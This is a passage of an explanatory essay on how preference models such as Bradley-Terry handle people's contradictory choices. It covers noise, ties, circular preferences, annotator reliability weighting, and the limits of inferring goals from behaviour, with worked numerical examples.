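Some of the cases may be slips. Four of the printed examples, including the greeting, contain a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, where a slider might rest if nobody moved it. In other cases, the person may have scored two identical responses side by side rather than at different times. After the opening exchange, PRISM showed participants two responses from the same model, and two replies to a message like "thank you" could easily be identical. Participants might have scored the copies differently because the task seemed to call for a ranking. Kirk and colleagues accept that the slider adds some noise to each person's scores, since it requires more thought than a simple choice.

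Whatever the explanation, the three scores for the greeting don't help show what that person values. The two scores for the Kanye West answer are more useful, because they might show that the person cares about both balance and directness. To find out, a researcher could ask the person to score balance and directness separately.

### Are the less consistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency pushes harm ratings downward. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from a random set of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. People with a ratio above the median gave harm ratings 13 points lower, on average, than people below it. The correlation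 between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65.

This ratio depends on how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, not on whether they give conflicting answers to one question. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests on the same topic that range from harmless to clearly harmful. Someone who rates five increasingly harmful requests about privacy 5, 20, 40, 70 and 95 has put them in a sensible order, but counts as less consistent than someone who rates all five around 85 because they concern privacy. So the "inconsistent" people may be the ones who judge each request separately instead of reacting to its topic. They would give lower ratings to the harmless requests, which could produce the correlation without anyone contradicting themselves.

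The paper's headline result is that filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the majority classification of 18.6% of requests between harmful and harmless. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and called a request harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. According to the appendix, drawing panels only from the more consistent half of raters flipped the classification of 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and drawing them only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The two add up to 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to combine both filters.

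Even the 11% figure needs a comparison, because panels drawn from a random half of the raters might also flip some requests. Li and colleagues chose nearly two thirds of their requests from the middle of the harm scale, where a slightly different panel can change the majority classification. The flips also don't show which classification was right. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

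They found almost no relation between the ratio and people's age, education, politics or other traits. If the ratio does measure something undesirable, a developer could not avoid it by recruiting different kinds of people.

### Would a better noise model be enough?

One could object that this sorting is unnecessary because a sufficiently flexible model might fit any patterns in the contradictions without anyone deciding what they mean. For example, statisticians can extend the Bradley-Terry model to give each person their own noise level and each item its own difficulty.

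Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a developer should discard an answer with no opinion behind it, fix a confusing question, and ask again, more carefully, about an opinion formed on the spot. A single noise scale obscures the difference between an uninformative answer and one that is informative as long as the question's wording stays the same. The researchers also report that the inconsistency they found leans towards lower harm ratings, a bias that standard noise models handle badly.

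The second point is weak, even setting aside the doubts about the ratio. A model can include a separate average severity and noise level for each rater, so it can represent raters who are both lenient and noisy.

The first point is stronger, but it is more about data than formulas. Suppose one person always picks A under one wording and picks it half the time under another, while a second person picks A 75% of the time under both. If each wording comes up equally often, both people pick A 75% of the time overall. A model with a term for wording can tell them apart, but only if someone asked both versions and recorded which one each answer was for. Most feedback datasets contain no repeats or rewordings, so they couldn't be used to estimate that term.

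Inattention is another possible explanation, but Ghafouri and colleagues respond that contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items consistently. This makes general carelessness less likely, though a careful person can still slip occasionally.

They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job, and they suggest 15 to 20 repeated items per person. That is enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to make fine distinctions between people, because if a person's retest agreement is 80%, 20 repeats estimate it only to within about 18 percentage points.

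### When the person cares about the whole pattern

Flanigan and Si show that a person with a settled opinion can give different answers to the same question, contrary to the definition used so far. This is because some of the things people care about concern the overall pattern of decisions, and no single case can satisfy or violate them.

In their model, a person has several priorities, each with a weight. Each priority ranks whole decision rules, which specify what to do in every case that might come up. Someone can try to save as many people as possible by taking one case at a time, but they can't share benefits equally that way, because whether a choice is fair depends on who gets what in the other cases.

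Their simplest example has two goods and two recipients. Suppose Maria runs a charity with two identical laptops to give away, and Ana and Ben are the candidates for both. There are four possible rules, which are to give both laptops to Ana, both to Ben, the first to Ana and the second to Ben, or the first to Ben and the second to Ana. If Maria cares about equality, she gives a value of 1 to the two rules that split the laptops and 0 to the others. The first laptop should then go to whoever isn't getting the second. If Maria knows nothing about the second laptop, equality gives her equal reason to pick either person for the first.

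Suppose Maria has ten laptops to give, one a week, and alternates between Ana and Ben. A record that lists only the two candidates contains the same choice ten times, decided each way five times. By the measures used for the kidney choices, her decisions are as unstable as possible. The Bradley-Terry model gives Ana and Ben equal scores. A copying model built on those scores would toss a coin each week, and about 11% of the time one person would end up with at least eight of the ten laptops. A smoothing model would have to break the tie, and if it always did so the same way, one person would get all ten. Neither model does what Maria wants. Her choices become completely predictable if the record also includes who got the previous laptop.

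Asking Maria about each laptop in isolation can also mislead a learner. Suppose Ana is her niece, and Maria gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1. When she considers one laptop alone, equality gives her no reason to prefer either person, so she leans towards Ana because of the family tie. She does the same for the other laptop. A learner that assumes each case stands alone would conclude that Maria cares only about family, and would give both laptops to Ana. By Maria's weights, that outcome is worth 0.10, while one laptop each is worth 0.95.

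Maria's concern for equality also makes her look noisier. Because family has a weight of only 0.1, the difference in evidence between Ana and Ben is small. With the noise setting from Flanigan and Si's simulations, Maria would pick Ana about 62% of the time, and her retest agreement would be 53%. Someone who cared only about family would pick Ana 99% of the time. A modeller who saw Maria's answers might conclude that she weakly preferred her niece and had no strong views, when she has a strong view about equality that she can't express by answering this question.

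Flanigan and Si prove that asking more questions of this kind doesn't help. When a priority cancels out this way in every comparison, a learner can't infer its weight from the answers. At most, the priority changes how noisy the answers appear, and the learner can't tell that apart from ordinary noise.

If the priority doesn't cancel exactly, the comparisons can be misleading. Suppose Maria wants Ana to get 55% of the laptops and Ben 45%, and measures unfairness by adding the squared distances from these targets. The unfairness is 0.005 if each gets one laptop, 0.405 if Ana gets both, and 0.605 if Ben gets both. If the second laptop is going to Ben, giving the first to Ana rather than Ben reduces the unfairness by 0.60. If the second is going to Ana, giving the first to Ben rather than Ana reduces it by 0.40. Averaged over the two possibilities, Maria has slightly more reason to pick Ana,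 and the same is true for the other laptop. A learner that takes each case separately would fit her answers perfectly with the rule that Ana should always get the laptop, although Maria wants a nearly even split. Priorities of this kind can also produce circular preferences.

These results depend on Flanigan and Si's assumption that a person treats all the possible patterns of other decisions alike. A real Maria might assume that her niece has already received plenty of help, in which case equality would favour Ben. Her answers would then contain some information about equality, mixed with her guess about the other cases. The proofs show what can go wrong with isolated comparisons but not how often it does, which will vary with the subject. Many people who allocate scarce goods care about fair shares, but a consultant estimating hours usually has no need to balance one estimate against the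 others.

### Choosing while torn

Priorities that apply to one case at a time can also conflict. Flanigan and Si handle this by adding up the evidence for each option separately. The evidence might be 0.45 on each side in a choice between a mother and a thousand strangers, and 0.01 on each side in a choice between a sandwich and a plastic bag. The difference is zero in both choices, but the total is 0.90 in the first and 0.02 in the second. In their model, a person is indifferent when the total is small, and torn when the total is large but the difference is small relative to it.

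Some evidence suggests that people do feel torn about such choices. Flanigan and Si studied transcripts of interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney decisions. One participant had to choose between a patient who would live ten more years and had a dependent, and one who would live twenty more and had none. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," the participant said. Eighteen of the 20 showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight showed signs on at least two of their three decisions. But the signs included phrases like "probably" and "I guess", which people also use out of politeness or habit.

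Flanigan and Si simulated what happens to a model when such people have to choose anyway. In each decision, a rule had to select one of five candidates, each described by five features. The simulated person gave every feature a weight, and the learner tried to recover the weights from forced choices between two candidates. The learner assumed that the person followed the Bradley-Terry model throughout. But when the simulated person was torn or indifferent, they instead tossed a coin, went by the most important feature that could decide between the two, or picked the candidate more like themselves. Flanigan and Si repeated the simulation for 40 sets of weights.

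| What the person did when undecided | Average loss from the learned rule | Worst-case loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Went by the most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate more like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is a share of the typical gap in value between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss is a share of the largest possible gap. The learned rule therefore did nearly as well as the person's true weights on an ordinary decision, but it could still do much worse on unusual combinations of candidates. The learned weights were also less accurate than one would expect from the average losses, with errors of 14% to 24% of the maximum possible. This matters if someone wants to use the weights to describe what the person values.

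The learner's errors depended on how the person decided. When the person fell back on the most important feature, the learner gave that feature too much weight in 38 of 40 runs. When they favoured candidates like themselves, the learned weights shifted towards their own characteristics in 35 of 40. When they tossed a coin, the weights did not shift in either direction.

These people were simulated, and the researchers chose how often they would be undecided, so the percentages are not estimates for real people. Flanigan and Si propose letting people report that they are undecided. Without that option, repeating the questions would catch people who toss a coin when torn, because they would contradict themselves, but it would miss people who always fall back on the same rule of thumb.

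## Fitting a choice model to contradictory choices

The usual way of fitting a Bradley-Terry model treats all of a person's contradictions alike, whatever they mean. It uses maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose someone choosing between three apartments, A, B and C, compares each pair ten times. They pick A over B eight times, B over C eight times, and C over A six times, so their majority choices form a cycle.

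### Maximum likelihood step by step

For any trial scores, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability for each choice. If p(AB) is the probability of picking A over B, the probability of the whole record is

p(AB)⁸ × (1 − p(AB))² × p(BC)⁸ × (1 − p(BC))² × p(AC)⁴ × (1 − p(AC))⁶

The best scores maximise this product. Differentiating its logarithm with respect to one option's score gives the number of times the person chose that option minus the number of times the model predicts. At the maximum, the two numbers must be equal for every option. Here the person chose A 12 times (eight times over B and four times over C), B 10 times and C 8 times. The software adjusts the scores until the predicted totals match:

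| Trial scores for A, B and C | Predicted wins for A, B and C |
| --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10 |
| 0.2, 0, −0.2 | 11.5, 10, 8.5 |
| 0.27, 0, −0.27 | 12, 10, 8 |
| 0.4, 0, −0.4 | 12.9, 10, 7.1 |

The fitted scores are therefore about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. They match the totals but not the pairs:

| Choice | Observed | Predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 80% | 57% |
| B over C | 80% | 57% |
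| A over C | 40% | 63% |

The three predictions no longer form a circle, and each is off by about 23 percentage points. A smoothing model built on these scores would always choose A over C, although the person did so only four times in ten.

No other scores could have kept the circle, because in a Bradley-Terry model the probabilities for two of the pairs determine the third. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) gives the formula:

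p(AC) = p(AB) × p(BC) / (1 + 2 × p(AB) × p(BC) − p(AB) − p(BC))

A model that matched the observed 80% for the first two pairs would have to predict 94% for the third. Maximum likelihood instead spreads the error over all three pairs.

As Hamilton and colleagues explain, the win totals contain everything the model uses from the record. If one choice of A over B, one of B over C and one of C over A are all reversed, each option loses one win and gains another, so the totals don't change. Doing this twice turns the apartment record into an orderly one, in which the person picks A over B, B over C and A over C six times each. The model produces the same scores from both records.

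A modeller can catch the problem by comparing the predictions with the observed choices. If the person followed a Bradley-Terry model, a misfit this large would occur less than 1% of the time. But this check needs repeated choices, because one circle could easily be chance.

### More data does not bring the circle back

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that with enough data the fit converges on the Bradley-Terry model closest to the person's real choice probabilities. The measure of closeness weights each pair by how often the person compared it.

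The fitted ranking can therefore depend on how often the modeller asked each question. Suppose the apartment hunter had compared A and B 100 times instead of ten, and still picked A 80% of the time. The model would now predict 77% for A over B, 74% for A over C, and 46% for B over C. It would rank C above B, even though the person picked B over C eight times in ten and their tastes haven't changed.

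Pukdee and colleagues also simulated preferences that no set of scores could reproduce. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. For preferences that did follow a Bradley-Terry model, it fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

Maximum likelihood also fails when there are no contradictions. If someone always picks A over B, B over C and A over C, widening the gaps between the scores always makes those choices more probable, so the best scores are infinite. Butler, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, attributes the exact condition for finite scores to Ford (1957). However the options are divided into two groups, the person must have picked something from each group over something from the other at least once. Modellers usually avoid the problem by penalising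 extreme scores. Without a penalty, the size of the scores depends entirely on how often people contradict themselves.

### Strong preferences or little noise?

The Bradley-Terry formula has no separate term for noise. A modeller can add one by dividing the difference between the scores by a noise level, s. Doubling both s and all the scores leaves every probability unchanged. So if two people both pick A over B 73% of the time, the modeller can't tell from their choices whether one of them cares twice as much as the other and also answers twice as erratically.

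The standard model sets s to 1. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates s while requiring a user's weights on different qualities of a text to add up to one. This constraint gives s a definite value, but a high value could still mean either that the user answers carelessly or doesn't care much about any of the qualities.

The ambiguity is harmless if the model only has to predict choices made under the same conditions. Copying a person's inconsistencies requires the right probabilities, and smoothing them out requires knowing which option has the higher score. Neither depends on how one divides the result between strength of preference and noise. But the ambiguity matters if someone adds up scores across people, because a person who answers erratically gets smaller scores and so less influence, however much they care.

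Suppose someone picks their favourites 88% of the time in the morning but 73% at night. Their log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of picking the favourite) halve, from 2 in the morning to 1 at night. A modeller can attribute this to twice as much noise at night, but only by assuming that the person cares equally at both times.

### Errors that lean one way

Maximum likelihood cannot distinguish an error that favours one option from a preference for that option. Suppose a person has no preference between A and B but picks whichever is on the left 70% of the time. If A is always on the left, the model scores A 0.85 higher than B, and more data only makes the modeller more confident in this difference.

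Shuffling the positions only partly solves the problem. Suppose A's true lead is 1, which should produce 73% for A, and being on the left adds another 1 to an option's score. The person picks A 88% of the time when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. The average is 69%, which the model converts to a lead of 0.8. Shuffling removes the favouritism towards A, but it also makes the person's preference look weaker. Adding a term for position to the model recovers the full lead, provided someone recorded the layouts.

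Shuffling can't fix errors that depend on an option's features, as when Flanigan and Si's simulated people favoured candidates like themselves.

Even random errors can distort the scores. If someone answers one question in ten by tossing a coin, the model underestimates large gaps more than small ones. A true gap of 5 shrinks to 2.8, while a gap of 0.5 shrinks only to 0.45. A model could include a separate rate for these lapses, but estimating it requires some questions with obvious answers.

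### Weighting annotators by reliability

AI developers often collect several people's answers to the same comparison, so they can estimate whose answers to trust. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) propose Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization. The method assumes that each comparison has one true answer, which may be a tie. It estimates the true answers from the annotators' votes and the current estimates of their reliability, then re-estimates each annotator's reliability from how well their votes match those answers, and repeats both steps.

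Suppose three annotators who are right 60% of the time vote for A, and two who are right 90% of the time vote for B. Ignoring ties, the probability of these votes is 0.6³ × 0.1², or about 0.002, if A is better, and 0.4³ × 0.9², or about 0.052, if B is better. If both answers were equally likely to be better before the vote, B is now 24 times as likely as A to be better, even though A got more votes.

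The method then gives more weight in training to comparisons that reliable annotators agree on. It measures agreement by adding up the reliabilities on each side. In this example both sides add up to 1.8, so the comparison counts as evenly split and gets the lowest weight, even though the previous step gave one answer a 96% probability. The lowest weight is one half, so disputed comparisons still have considerable influence.

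Huang, Zong and colleagues tested the method with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, the method raised a Llama model's win rate on a set of difficult prompts from 43.7% to 46.6%. A Qwen model's rate fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gain was on another dataset with a different training algorithm, where the Llama model's win rate rose from 6.1% to 26.1%. But the same model scored 36.9% before any of this training, so the method recovered only part of what the training had lost. That dataset had no annotator identities, so the researchers estimated the reliability of positions in the list of answers instead of the reliability of annotators.

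The method removes an individual's contradictions and can also remove their settled views. It treats someone who consistently disagrees with the other annotators as unreliable, however steady their own answers are. With only one annotator, the method has no independent votes to compare. A modeller could treat one person's sessions as separate annotators, but if the person changed their mind near the end, the earlier sessions would outvote the later ones.

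### Ties

Some reversals occur only because the person had to pick a side. In 1970 Roger Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry model to include ties. The three possible answers have probabilities proportional to

A: exp(uA)  B: exp(uB)  tie: ν × exp((uA + uB) / 2)

where ν reflects how readily the person declares a tie. If ν is 1 and the scores are equal, each answer has a probability of one third. If A leads by 2, the probabilities are 67% for A, 9% for B and 24% for a tie. A tie therefore suggests that the two scores are close, which would otherwise take several contradictory answers to establish.

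Flanigan and Si simulated how much this information helps. When people were undecided moderately often, a learner that used their reports of indecision had a total error in its weights of 0.014 after 100 questions, where the maximum is 2. A standard Bradley-Terry learner trained on forced choices had an error of 0.16, even though those choices followed its noise model exactly. Discarding the undecided answers gave the largest error, 0.34. Letting people say whether they were torn or indifferent, rather than just "undecided", made almost no difference.

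These simulated people reported their indecision accurately, whereas real people might say "undecided" to save effort. The learner also chose its own questions, which probably increased the benefit. Still, the result is a warning about the common practice of discarding ties. Huang, Zong and colleagues discard every comparison that their method classifies as a tie, which is 29% of MultiPref. Their ties come from combining several people's votes, so discarding them may not cause the losses seen in the simulation. But in a record of one person's choices, ties are some of the best evidence of which options are close.

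### Distributions over scores

A person's view of one option may vary much more than their view of another. Distributional preference learning, which Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2023, handles this by giving each option a distribution of possible scores. In one version the distributions are normal, with a mean m and a standard deviation d for each option, and

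P(A over B) = Φ((mA − mB) / √(dA² + dB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, the person picks A 92% of the time. If A's standard deviation is 3, they pick it only 63% of the time. The model can therefore represent someone who is steady about most apartments but keeps changing their mind about one.

The normal version keeps such reversals but still removes circles, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Other distributions can produce a circle. Suppose A's score is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 5/9.

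The spread of a person's scores is different from a modeller's uncertainty about them. Shen and colleagues estimate a distribution over a user's weights, which describes which fixed weights are plausible given the user's choices so far. More choices should narrow that distribution, but a person who really varies will keep varying however many choices the modeller collects. In their model, that variation goes into the noise term s.

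### Models that allow circles

A modeller can preserve circular preferences by adding a separate circular part to the scores. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, divide the log-odds of each choice into a part that fits a ranking and a part that represents circular preferences.

For the apartments, the log-odds are 1.39 for A over B, 1.39 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A. Their average, 1.06, is the circular part. Subtracting it leaves 0.33, 0.33 and −0.65, which, apart from rounding, fit scores of 0.33 for A, 0 for B and −0.33 for C. Adding the two parts reproduces the observed 80% for A over B, 80% for B over C and 40% for A over C.

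The ranking scores here differ from the 0.27, 0 and −0.27 that maximum likelihood gave, even though the person compared every pair equally often. Okahara and colleagues point out that with win-or-lose data, a balanced design like this one doesn't guarantee that an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit will recover the ranking part of the preferences.

For ten options, the ranking requires only nine score differences but the circular part requires 36 numbers, so an unrestricted fit would treat every chance circle as a real preference. Okahara and colleagues therefore pull the circular part towards zero unless the data clearly support it. This mostly removes circles that appear once but keeps those that recur in the same direction. Their model can also rank options in groups, leaving the order within a group open where the evidence is too weak. They tested it on simulated data and on records of which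 animals dominate which, so its performance on human choices is still unknown.

Some AI models can represent circular preferences among responses to a prompt. The General Preference Model, which *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, does this by giving each response a direction in space instead of a single score. In two dimensions, the directions are like the hands of a clock, and the log-odds that one response is preferred to another depend on the sine of the angle between them. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart form a circle in which each beats the next.

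This version can't represent a fourth response that beats all three. Each response beats only those within half a turn on one side of it, and three responses that form a circle never fit within half a turn. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that adding dimensions helps, but that for any fixed number of dimensions, some circles are too complex for the model to represent a response that beats every member. Their model adds an ordinary Bradley-Terry score to the directions, so a response can beat all the others by having a high score.

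They tested the combined model on artificial preferences in which three responses beat one another in a circle and a fourth beat all three. It learned which response won faster than a four-dimensional General Preference Model did, and was more accurate at the end. The two-dimensional version never learned the circle.

The evidence from real feedback is much weaker. On a benchmark that mostly requires picking the best of four responses, the combined model scored 57.6% with a small language model, compared with 55.9% for Bradley-Terry and 56.4% for the best General Preference Model. With a larger language model, the scores were 71.0%, 70.1% and 70.1%. Huang, Li and colleagues emphasise the combined model's advantage on questions with several correct answers, but with the larger language model that advantage was only one percentage point. Judging by the percentages, this part of the test probably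 has 102 items, so the difference would be a single item. The benchmark also doesn't test whether anyone has circular preferences, so a more flexible model could do better on it for other reasons.

If the training data come from many people, their combined choices can be circular even if each person's are consistent. Suppose one person ranks the apartments A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A circular model preserves a person's contradictions only if the modeller fits it to that person's choices.

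### Borrowing from other people

A record of one person's choices is often too short to fit a model from scratch, so modellers also use what they know about other people. For illustration, suppose people in general pick A over B 60% of the time, and the modeller counts this as ten earlier choices by the person. If the person then picks A once in four choices, the estimate is (6 + 1) / (10 + 4), or 50%. If they pick A at the same rate over 100 choices, the estimate is 28%. When the record is short, this method treats much of what is unusual about a person as noise, whether it is a mistake or a real preference.

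PReF and LoRe, two methods from 2025 that Shen and colleagues describe, learn a set of scoring components from many users and then estimate how much weight a new user gives each one. This requires far fewer choices from the new user, but if that person's taste isn't a mixture of the shared components, no amount of their data will capture it. A weighted sum of scores is still a single score, so these methods can't represent circular preferences either.

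Shen and colleagues' method estimates how much a user values different qualities, such as how clear or expressive a story is, without using other people's choices. It measures 16 to 29 qualities, depending on the task, and starts with equal weights, which it updates from the user's choices. The researchers had trained a version of a language model for each quality, and they blended these versions in proportion to the estimated weights. After making 100 choices, a simulated user preferred the personalised model's output to an equal blend's in 92% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories.

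With 100 choices, estimates that started from equal weights varied less from one sample of choices to another than maximum likelihood estimates did, but simulated users preferred the maximum likelihood outputs in 72%, 55% and 57% of decided comparisons. With only 10 or 25 simulated choices, the choices added little to the starting assumptions. The method's 90% ranges contained the true values about 89% of the time, but ranges based on the starting assumptions alone were about as accurate and as narrow.

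None of these results show how well the method works when a person contradicts themselves. Language models simulated most of the users, and the researchers kept a choice only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two responses. This filter removed many contradictions before the fitting.

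## What choices alone cannot reveal

A choice model can predict everything a person does and still not show what they want. People's choices depend on their goals and on how they pursue them, biases included, and different combinations of the two can lead to exactly the same choices. This doesn't matter for predicting or copying the person, but anyone who wants a model without the person's mistakes first has to decide which choices were mistakes.

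Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner turns the reward function into actions and contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation can't work out the reward function, because for any reward function there is some planner that turns it into that behaviour.

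### Explanations that always fit

Suppose Nora eats in a canteen that offers fruit or cake for dessert. Whatever she picks from day to day, three explanations fit:

- Her goal is to do exactly what she does, and she pursues it perfectly. She wanted cake every time she took cake.
- Her goal is the opposite, and she always does the worst thing by its standard. She wanted fruit every time she took cake.
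- She has no goal. She would act the same way whatever was good for her, and no dessert is better for her than another.

An assistant acting on the first explanation would repeat her choices. Acting on the second, it would reverse them all, and acting on the third, it could pursue any goal. This ambiguity is worse than the one between strong preferences and low noise, which doesn't change how she ranks the options.

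The assistant also can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, its loss under some possible goal is at least half the worst possible loss. If it must serve one of two desserts, its safest policy is to toss a coin, which on average loses half the difference in value between them.

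### Fruit on Sunday, cake on Monday

Nobody would take the last two explanations seriously, but ordinary explanations can be just as hard to separate. Suppose Nora resolves to eat more fruit. Every Sunday she orders Monday's dessert in advance, and she orders fruit 90% of the time. On Monday she is free to switch, and she ends up taking cake 70% of the time (invented numbers). In the Bradley-Terry formula, this means that fruit leads by 2.2 on Sundays and cake leads by 0.85 on Mondays. At least three readings produce these numbers exactly:

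| Reading | What Nora wants | What distorts her choices | What an assistant should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temptation | Fruit, by 2.2 | The sight of cake adds 3.05 to its score on Mondays | Hold her to the Sunday order |
| Pressure | Cake, by 0.85 | The wish to seem disciplined adds 3.05 to fruit's score on Sundays | Ignore the Sunday order and serve cake |
| Changing wants | Fruit when she plans, and usually cake when she eats | Nothing | Ask her on Monday |

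Another hundred weeks of data would make the estimates of 90% and 70% more precise, but would not show which reading is right. If the canteen hid the cake and Nora then stuck to fruit, that would not settle the question either. It would fit both the temptation reading and the idea that seeing cake makes her really want it. If the second is right, hiding the cake deprives her of something she would have enjoyed.

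### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. If a pair fits a person's behaviour, running the planner on the reward function produces that behaviour, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. A few extra instructions turn that program into any of the three explanations that always fit, so all three are close to the minimum length.

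They also argue that the pair most people would consider reasonable has a longer description. It would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and one person's judgments can change with the order of the questions.

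This is the weaker part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest one available. For example, the equations behind a tide table contain more information than the table, because they also cover next year's tides, yet they may take less space to write down. A standard simplicity rule halves a program's weight for every extra bit, so if the reasonable pair were the shortest by ten bits, the rule would favour it by about 1,000 to 1 over each of the three rivals.

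The argument about reversed goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse both the goal and the planner in any reasonable account of a person, the new account predicts the same behaviour. For example, someone who wants to be healthy and often slips becomes someone who wants to be ill and usually fails. The programs for the two accounts differ in length by only the few instructions needed to reverse the signs, so simplicity gives no strong reason to prefer either.

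It doesn't settle Nora's case either, because the temptation, pressure and changing-wants readings each need two numbers: 2.2 and 3.05 for temptation, 0.85 and 3.05 for pressure, and 2.2 and 0.85 for changing wants.

### Normative assumptions

Choosing between such readings requires an assumption about the person's goals or planning that observation alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. For example, assuming that people are not trying to achieve the opposite of what they want rules out the reversed goal. Assuming that what people choose in advance reflects their goals better than what they choose on the spot favours the temptation reading of Nora's choices.

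People make such assumptions all the time, usually without noticing. They often agree about who has made a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. Revealed preference also depends on an assumption, that people choose what they want. The Bradley-Terry model, when used to measure what people want, adds the assumption that their errors are random.

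The result shows that every method of learning what a person wants contains an assumption that a better fit to the person's choices can't confirm, but it doesn't show that such learning is impossible.

### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

One reply is to study a person's biases where their goal is known, and then correct for those biases elsewhere. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learning algorithm can determine whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later if it accounts for the student's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take, but not if it treats all errors as random.

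Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people who moved around grids in search of rewards. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid them, or misjudged the risk of slipping. The researchers also made a noisy version of each, for twelve kinds of person in total. A neural network had to learn how each person planned and what they were after. The researchers then computed the best plan for the inferred goals and measured how much of the available reward it earned:

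| What the learner assumed or knew | Share of possible reward |
| --- | --- |
| The person plans perfectly | 67% |
| The person plans well, apart from random errors | 80% |
| The person's goals in 7,000 of 8,000 grids | 90% |
| No goals, but the person plans nearly perfectly | 86% |
| Neither goals nor how well the person plans | 3% |

The last row is a practical example of what Armstrong and Mindermann proved. This learner predicted people's choices best. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72% of moves in new grids, compared with 62% for the learner with access to most of the goals. Yet its inferred goals were almost useless. They earned the same 2.6% for all twelve kinds of person, which suggests that they led to the same plan whichever kind the learner had watched. A modeller who judged these learners only by their predictions would have chosen the one that had learned least about people's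 goals.

Shah and colleagues are cautious about the successes because a neural network plans less accurately than an exact method. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planner earned 98%, compared with 87% for the learner that knew most of the goals. But the exact planner did badly with several of the noisy simulated people and averaged only 72% over all twelve.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the planner and train a network to infer goals directly from behaviour, using examples with known goals. On the same grids, the network matched or beat Shah and colleagues' method for every kind of person. In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to move an object to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed an arm reaching towards the goal without picking anything up. Policies trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance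 to the goal, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the demonstrations made no progress.

This is consistent with the impossibility result, because the known goals provide information that the behaviour doesn't. But real people's goals are hard to know. A researcher could pay Nora to resist pressing a button, and would then know roughly what she was trying to do, but would still have to assume that she gives in to the urge to press it the way she gives in to cake. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues also require the behaviour in training to be of the same kind as the behaviour in use.

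A person's planning can also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning, and points out that earlier attempts to learn from imperfect behaviour assume that the person's way of acting is fixed. That assumption would fail for Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants, whose lottery choices became more consistent over five rounds.

### When a bias reveals a goal

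If a modeller does know someone's bias, the bias can make that person's goals easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging between two other cars. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in the same way however much they cared about speed, so an observer learned almost nothing about their goals. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. Identifying which of four possible goals a driver had would take two yes-or-no questions, and the short-sighted driver's behaviour gave about as much information as the answer to one.

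Random errors can help for the same reason, because people reverse themselves more often when two options are close, as in Thurstone's account. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases noisy behaviour completely reveals a goal about which perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing.

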